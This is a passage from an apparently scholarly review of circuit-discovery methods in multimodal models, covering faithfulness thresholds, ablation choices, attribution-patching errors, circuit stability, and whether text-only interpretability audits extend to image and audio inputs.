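| The component matters | Patch it in an otherwise intact run, and compare the effect with that of random components | Golovanevsky and colleagues patch single heads in BLIP |
| The circuit is sufficient | Ablate everything outside it, and measure performance on new inputs | Nikankin and colleagues test text and image circuits |
| The circuit is necessary | Ablate the circuit and nothing else, and compare with a random set of the same size | Cho and colleagues remove text and audio circuits |
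| The mechanism is understood | Use the explanation to predict a new intervention, or to rebuild the computation | *Curve Circuits* rebuilds curve detectors by hand |

A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. In the red bus example, either the photograph or the caption is enough. A head that every answer passes through is necessary but can't do the task alone. Backup heads can also hide a component's normal role, as they did for the name movers in GPT-2 small.

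Multimodal studies most often estimate which components matter and then test whether the highest-scoring ones are sufficient. Fewer studies test whether those components are necessary. Cho and colleagues come closest to showing necessity, because removing the audio circuit sharply reduced the model's use of the recording in seven of eight comparisons. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components would show how much of that drop any ablation of that size would cause.

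The claim to understand a mechanism is the hardest to test because it requires explaining what each part computes. Wang and colleagues could check their account of the name movers by reading a name out of each head's output, but an image patch has no corresponding word to read out. As Joseph points out, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". All five labels fit the picture, but they lead to different predictions. If the patch represents "yellow", a similar value should appear on a lemon, and if it represents "wing", it should appear on a crow.

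Tools that translate a model's internal values into words can also fail on inputs other than text. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) applied one such tool to a language model that receives graphs, such as networks of linked papers, as extra tokens. The words it produced for text tokens changed from layer to layer, as expected, but those for graph tokens stayed the same, so they gave no information about how the model used the graph.

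### What an 80% score leaves out

Nikankin et al. and Cho et al. both accept a circuit once its faithfulness exceeds 0.8. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes this as the usual target for text models too. The threshold is a convention, and nothing in the method establishes that a circuit becomes an explanation at 0.8.

Faithfulness is an average, so a circuit that scores 80% might recover 80% of the model's logit difference on every prompt, or all of it on 80 prompts out of 100 and none on the other 20. Suppose the caption gives away the answer in 80 of those prompts, and the other 20 require the image. A circuit that uses only captions could then score 80%. This case is hypothetical, but researchers can easily check for it by reporting faithfulness separately for prompts with and without a helpful caption.

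Some of these circuits are also large. Cho and colleagues' circuits for Qwen2-Audio contain 20% of the components, as do seven of Nikankin and colleagues' 15 image circuits. For comparison, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small covered 1.1% of head-position pairs. A fifth of Gemma-3-4B's decoder would be about 54 heads and 70,000 neurons, before counting positions.

Finding a circuit with 20% of a model's components narrows the search. Researchers can replace the values of the other 80% with values from a different input, and the model keeps most of its preference for the right answer. But the result doesn't identify an algorithm, and a set that large could implement several. If a visual task used four mechanisms, each with its own 5% of the components, a single search could return all four as one 20% circuit.

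### The replacement values can change the ranking

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had already found that, in text models, small changes in how researchers ablate a circuit can considerably change its measured faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine the more serious possibility that the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness.

The researchers started from published circuits for four text tasks and from ten small models with known mechanisms. For each circuit, they made alternatives of the same size by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit with other components. They then compared the circuits in pairs on two measures. The first was faithfulness, based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. The second was how often the circuit gave the model's own answer on 100 unseen prompts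 or, in the task about dates, a valid later year.

The table shows how often the more faithful of two alternative circuits did worse on the unseen prompts.

| Text task | Replaced with values from another prompt (%) | Replaced with averages (%) | Replaced with zeros (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Later year | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
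| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

When activations were replaced with zeros, faithfulness ranked circuits for the later-year task no better than chance, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were 25.5 percentage points worse on average. Even when the replacement values came from other prompts, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits returned by actual search methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG.

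Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit gives the components inside it inputs they would never get in normal use. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates these odd inputs. Restoring selected values from the normal run reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings, which supports this explanation, but the researchers chose those 100 cases and they may not be typical.

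The researchers also replaced values when they measured answers on unseen prompts, and they always took these values from other prompts, which biases the comparison in favor of the first column. Some disagreement is also expected because two circuits can give the same answer with quite different probabilities. With values from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuits were only 1.2 to 4.0 points worse on average in the four tasks. The results are good evidence that researchers should not choose between circuits based on a small difference in faithfulness, but weaker evidence that most faithful circuits are wrong.

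Images and sound could make context distortion worse. When two text prompts differ by one name, most of the early-layer activations are the same in both, so replacing them changes little. Two photographs usually differ at every position, so a test that keeps some components' activations from a picture of a puppy and takes the rest from a picture of a goat puts the model in a state that neither picture would produce. Two speech recordings that aren't aligned in time would have the same effect.

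This argument is an inference, because Geng and colleagues tested no image or audio models. The closest measurement comes from Golovanevsky and colleagues, who found that corrupting images with noise and with matched photographs identified different layers in the same models. This shows that the choice of corruption matters for images, but not that it matters more for images than for text.

Another approach avoids comparison inputs altogether. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replace part of each component's output $h$ with random noise:

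$$h' = \lambda h + (1 - \lambda)\,\epsilon.$$

The noise $\epsilon$ has the same mean and variance as the component's usual output. The weight $\lambda$ is close to 1 for a component that keeps its signal and close to 0 for one that loses it. An optimiser adjusts all the weights together, adding as much noise as it can while keeping the model's output nearly the same, and the components with the highest weights form the circuit.

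The method would spare researchers the work of editing photographs or aligning recordings, but Bian and colleagues tested it mainly on GPT-2. Comparing two pictures that differ only in the animal isolates what the model uses to tell the animals apart. Because the method doesn't use such a pair, the circuit it finds may also include whatever the model needs to read the question and produce a grammatical answer.

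### When the slope changes along the way

Attribution patching goes wrong when the slope it relies on isn't constant. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of patching a component as

$$\Delta = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the component's output, $g$ is the slope of the logit difference and $H$ describes how that slope changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second is usually the largest part of the error, and its size relative to the estimate gives a reliability score:

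$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\left|\delta^{\top} H \delta\right|}{2\left|g \cdot \delta\right|}.$$

A score near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

Suppose patching changes a component's output from 2 to 5, and the slope at the start is −0.4. Attribution patching predicts an effect of 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. If the slope rises by 0.2 for each unit of change, the second term is ½ × 0.2 × 3² = 0.9, and the true effect is −0.3. The reliability score is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. If the output changes by 6 instead of 3, the prediction is −2.4 but the true effect is +1.2, so attribution patching gets the sign wrong.

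Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in attribution patching arises in the layers after the component being patched. The curvature of the whole network along the patch was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04), so a component's own curvature doesn't show whether its score is reliable. They propose scoring all components with attribution patching, flagging the unreliable scores and correcting only those. For larger changes, they apply the correction in several small steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

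The error term grows with the square of the change in a component's output. Scores from comparison photographs that differ in lighting and background as well as in the animal could therefore be less reliable than scores from swapping a name in text, if the extra differences make each component's output change more. Nobody seems to have measured this for images with Zhang and Wang's score.

There is direct evidence that gradient estimates of patching effects can fail in multimodal models, but no direct evidence that the extra modality is the reason. The estimates closely matched real patching in one of Wulff and Cangelosi's two robot models and hardly matched it in the other, although both models took images and text.

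The correction is also harder to apply to a picture. Each component needs its own calculation, which is practical for Gemma-3-4B's 272 attention heads but not for 89 million position-specific neurons. A researcher could correct whole heads first, then examine individual positions only for the heads that matter.

### Several mechanisms under one score

A single faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows this by deliberately mixing two text tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "the key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say which object is in a particular box.

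In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits with 5% of the edges worked on their own task but not on the other. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. A single search on an equal mix of both tasks then found a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, about as well as the separate circuits or better. This circuit shared 28% of its edges with both original circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the box circuit. Researchers would have no reason to suspect from the scores alone that it contained two mechanisms.

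The same can happen within what people regard as one task. The researchers changed the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested each circuit on the other versions. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven pairs neither did. One circuit's faithfulness fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object in the list instead of the first.

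The overlap between circuits was a poor guide to whether they could replace each other. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for pairs where both circuits transferred, 0.55 where only one did and 0.45 where neither did. This is another reason not to infer from low overlap alone that text and image circuits work differently.

Some measured evidence shows the same problem for pictures. When Salazar and colleagues' model located an object, information from drawn shapes and from photographs took different routes to the answer. A search on a mix of drawings and photographs could combine the two routes, although nobody has shown that it does. A dataset with both pictures and captions could similarly combine a route for reading the caption with one for looking at the picture.

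*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes grouping prompts before the search, according to which edges have high scores on each. With images, the grouping would probably need to ignore position. Otherwise it might separate dogs on the left from dogs on the right, even if the model recognises both the same way.

### Circuits from different samples

Circuit searches average over examples, so their results depend on which examples the researcher uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this dependence for three text tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

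They first patched each edge exactly, one prompt at a time, in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. An edge with an average effect of 1 might therefore have an effect of 0.5 on one prompt and 1.5 on the next, and its estimated effect might even change sign.

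The researchers then drew 100 new datasets from each original one by bootstrapping, or picking prompts at random and allowing repeats. The circuits found on these datasets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561. The average was about 0.79 or 0.80 when they used newly generated or paraphrased prompts instead. Bootstrapping itself may partly explain the lower figure, because the repeats leave each dataset with only about 63% of the original prompts.

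Changing the search settings could have an even larger effect. For the indirect-object task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings produced circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge (a similarity of 0.071). But these circuits were also poor, since circuits with three to 12 edges gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is weak evidence about larger circuits that pass a faithfulness test, and it would help to repeat the comparison with those.

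Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrapped datasets. Vi-CD's circuits in vision encoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, but that test used fresh samples of pictures instead of bootstrapped datasets, and only 20 repetitions. The similarity measure counts every edge equally, so a circuit can fail because its minor edges vary, even if its important edges are stable. Weighting each edge by its effect would distinguish such a circuit from one whose important edges also vary.

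Multimodal studies often have fewer examples because someone has to make and check each picture or recording. For counting, Nikankin and colleagues had a quarter as many pictures as text prompts. If scores vary as much across pictures as across prompts, the average over pictures has about twice the sampling error. Scores for pictures may vary more, since objects change in size, position and background. This is also an inference, which running the search on 100 bootstrapped sets of pictures would test.

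The strength of the corruption also matters. When Méloux and colleagues added noise to the word embeddings in GPT-2 small at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5, the circuits changed with the strength, and their similarity varied most at around 0.2. Palit and colleagues added noise to image vectors in BLIP at only one strength, so their results may hold only near that value. Repeating their experiments at several strengths would be easy because the method needs no new pictures.

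### What successful steering shows

Researchers often test an explanation by steering the model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. If it does, as with the features that turned Mars into Earth, they can claim that an internal value can influence the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it.

Adding a large enough vector for the word "Earth" just before the output will always make a model say "Earth", but this reveals nothing about how the model recognises planets. Changes in earlier layers are more informative because the rest of the model has to process them, but a large enough change can still produce an answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

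Strengthening a feature is a weaker test of whether a model normally uses it than suppressing it on inputs that should activate it. Faisal and colleagues made Qwen2-Audio answer "happy" more often by strengthening certain features. If the model uses those features to recognise happiness, suppressing them should make it fail on recordings of happy people but leave its answers about sad or angry people mostly unchanged. If it failed on all emotions, that would suggest the features do something more general, such as registering that the speaker is emotional at all.

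Steering also needs a random control, because Żukowska and colleagues' test with random edges showed that merely disturbing a model can improve its answers. A gain that passes this control may still have several explanations, as the gains from back-patching do. An explanation gains support when it predicts something the others don't, such as which pictures the model should answer better on and which it should answer worse on.

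### Are other modalities the main obstacle?

Researchers have disagreed about how urgent this work is. In her 2024 post, Joseph argued that interpretability research on images and other inputs is crucial for safety, because leading models already take several kinds of input and future general-purpose systems will too. She also said that some text methods do not carry over directly because of technical differences, such as attention that runs in both directions and the lack of a standard vocabulary for images.

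A commenter on the post agreed that it was reasonable to study a variety of models but objected to the word "crucial". The commenter thought mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, so the main challenge was to show that it could work at all. The commenter compared the post's argument to saying that fusion research must not be limited to plants in the United States. Fusion plants will eventually have to work in many countries, but first someone has to build one that works. On this view, researchers should check that images and sound don't add a serious obstacle, but there is no strong reason to expect that they do.

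Another commenter thought images might even be easier to study. Image models are often much smaller than language models of comparable ability, and for some of them researchers know exactly what the right output is. The commenter also suspected that language makes models look more transparent than they are, because people search for concepts they already have words for. Joseph similarly replied that language may be the special case, since people have already divided the world into words, and that methods for images may turn out to be more general.

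Later work shows that images and sound do add obstacles. Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, attributes the slow progress on multimodal models to a lack of good ways to corrupt images. He has some stake in this diagnosis because he worked on one proposed solution, the matched photographs, but the contrast between noise and matched pairs supports it. He also reports that vision encoders represent some geometrically different shapes almost identically, and that models then score near zero at counting the shapes' sides. A circuit map of the decoder would miss the cause of that failure. Lin and colleagues described a substantial gap between researchers' understanding of language models and of multimodal models.

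Despite these obstacles, Nikankin et al. and Cho et al. found image and audio circuits that passed the same faithfulness test as text circuits. This is evidence against the broadest form of Agarwal's claim that multimodal models have no analogue to circuits. The most basic problems, including wrong rankings, unstable circuits and mixed mechanisms, all appeared in small text models on simple tasks, which supports the commenter's view of where the main difficulty lies. It doesn't support leaving images and sound to a quick check later, because several steps that are routine for text, such as matching positions and labelling features, need new methods for them.

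The commenter also proposed a standard for usefulness: a method should do some specific job better than existing methods, at least in a test. Few multimodal results meet this standard so far. Removing attention heads from CLIP protected it against misleading words in pictures less well than blurring the words did. Changing a single head in Whisper is more promising because it greatly reduced the model's repetition loops, but it still needs to be compared with ordinary ways of detecting and cutting repeated text.

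### What a text-only audit covers

In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities*, Joseph names controlling and auditing models as two motives for mechanistic interpretability. Auditors using it would look inside a model for mechanisms that produce dangerous or dishonest behaviour. If they use only written prompts, it is unclear how much of the result also holds for pictures and recordings.

In comparisons of text, image and audio circuits, the parts that process the question and produce the answer were largely interchangeable between written and other inputs, while the parts that process the data were not. A monitor at the question and answer positions might therefore still work when someone shows the model a request as a picture, though a monitor at the positions that hold the request would probably be less reliable. These studies tested tasks such as counting and arithmetic, so applying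 their results to refusals or deception is an inference.

Auditors could test whether the circuit for refusing written requests also handles images and speech. They could write 200 harmful requests, render each one as an image and as speech, and check whether the circuit remains faithful on those two versions. They would also need to remove the circuit and see whether the model stops refusing in all three cases. If the model keeps refusing spoken requests, it has another route for refusing them that the text audit missed.

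Some inputs have no written equivalent. Agarwal gives the example of a sarcastic speaker whose words are positive. The model called the recording negative because of the speaker's tone, but an explanation based on the transcript would point to the positive words. No set of written prompts would reveal the components that respond to tone.

Examining each input separately isn't enough either. In another of Agarwal's examples, a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and a doctor's notes. One tool highlights the lungs in the X-ray, another highlights symptoms in the notes, and the doctor concludes that the model used both, though it may have relied on the notes alone. To find out, an auditor has to change the X-ray while keeping the notes fixed, and then do the reverse. Agarwal proposes measuring how the explanation for one input changes when the other is removed.

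Auditors also need more than most circuit studies provide. One sufficient circuit can be enough to explain how a model answers a question, but an auditor who wants to rule out a behaviour has to find every route to it, and each additional kind of input may add more routes. A failed search is weak evidence that no route exists, especially if a different sample or ablation would have returned a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues warn that unstable results can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

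Image training changed how Buzeta and colleagues' small model solved written puzzles, so the findings of an audit done on a language model before such training may not hold afterwards, even for text.

The image and audio circuits described so far come from research on open models, not from system cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests of new models. They don't show whether any developer analysed circuits for image or audio input before a release in 2026. A developer that relied on such an analysis in a system card would need to state which kinds of input it covered and how the comparison inputs were made. The developer would also need to report the circuit's size, its faithfulness on new examples, and the effect of removing it from the full model.
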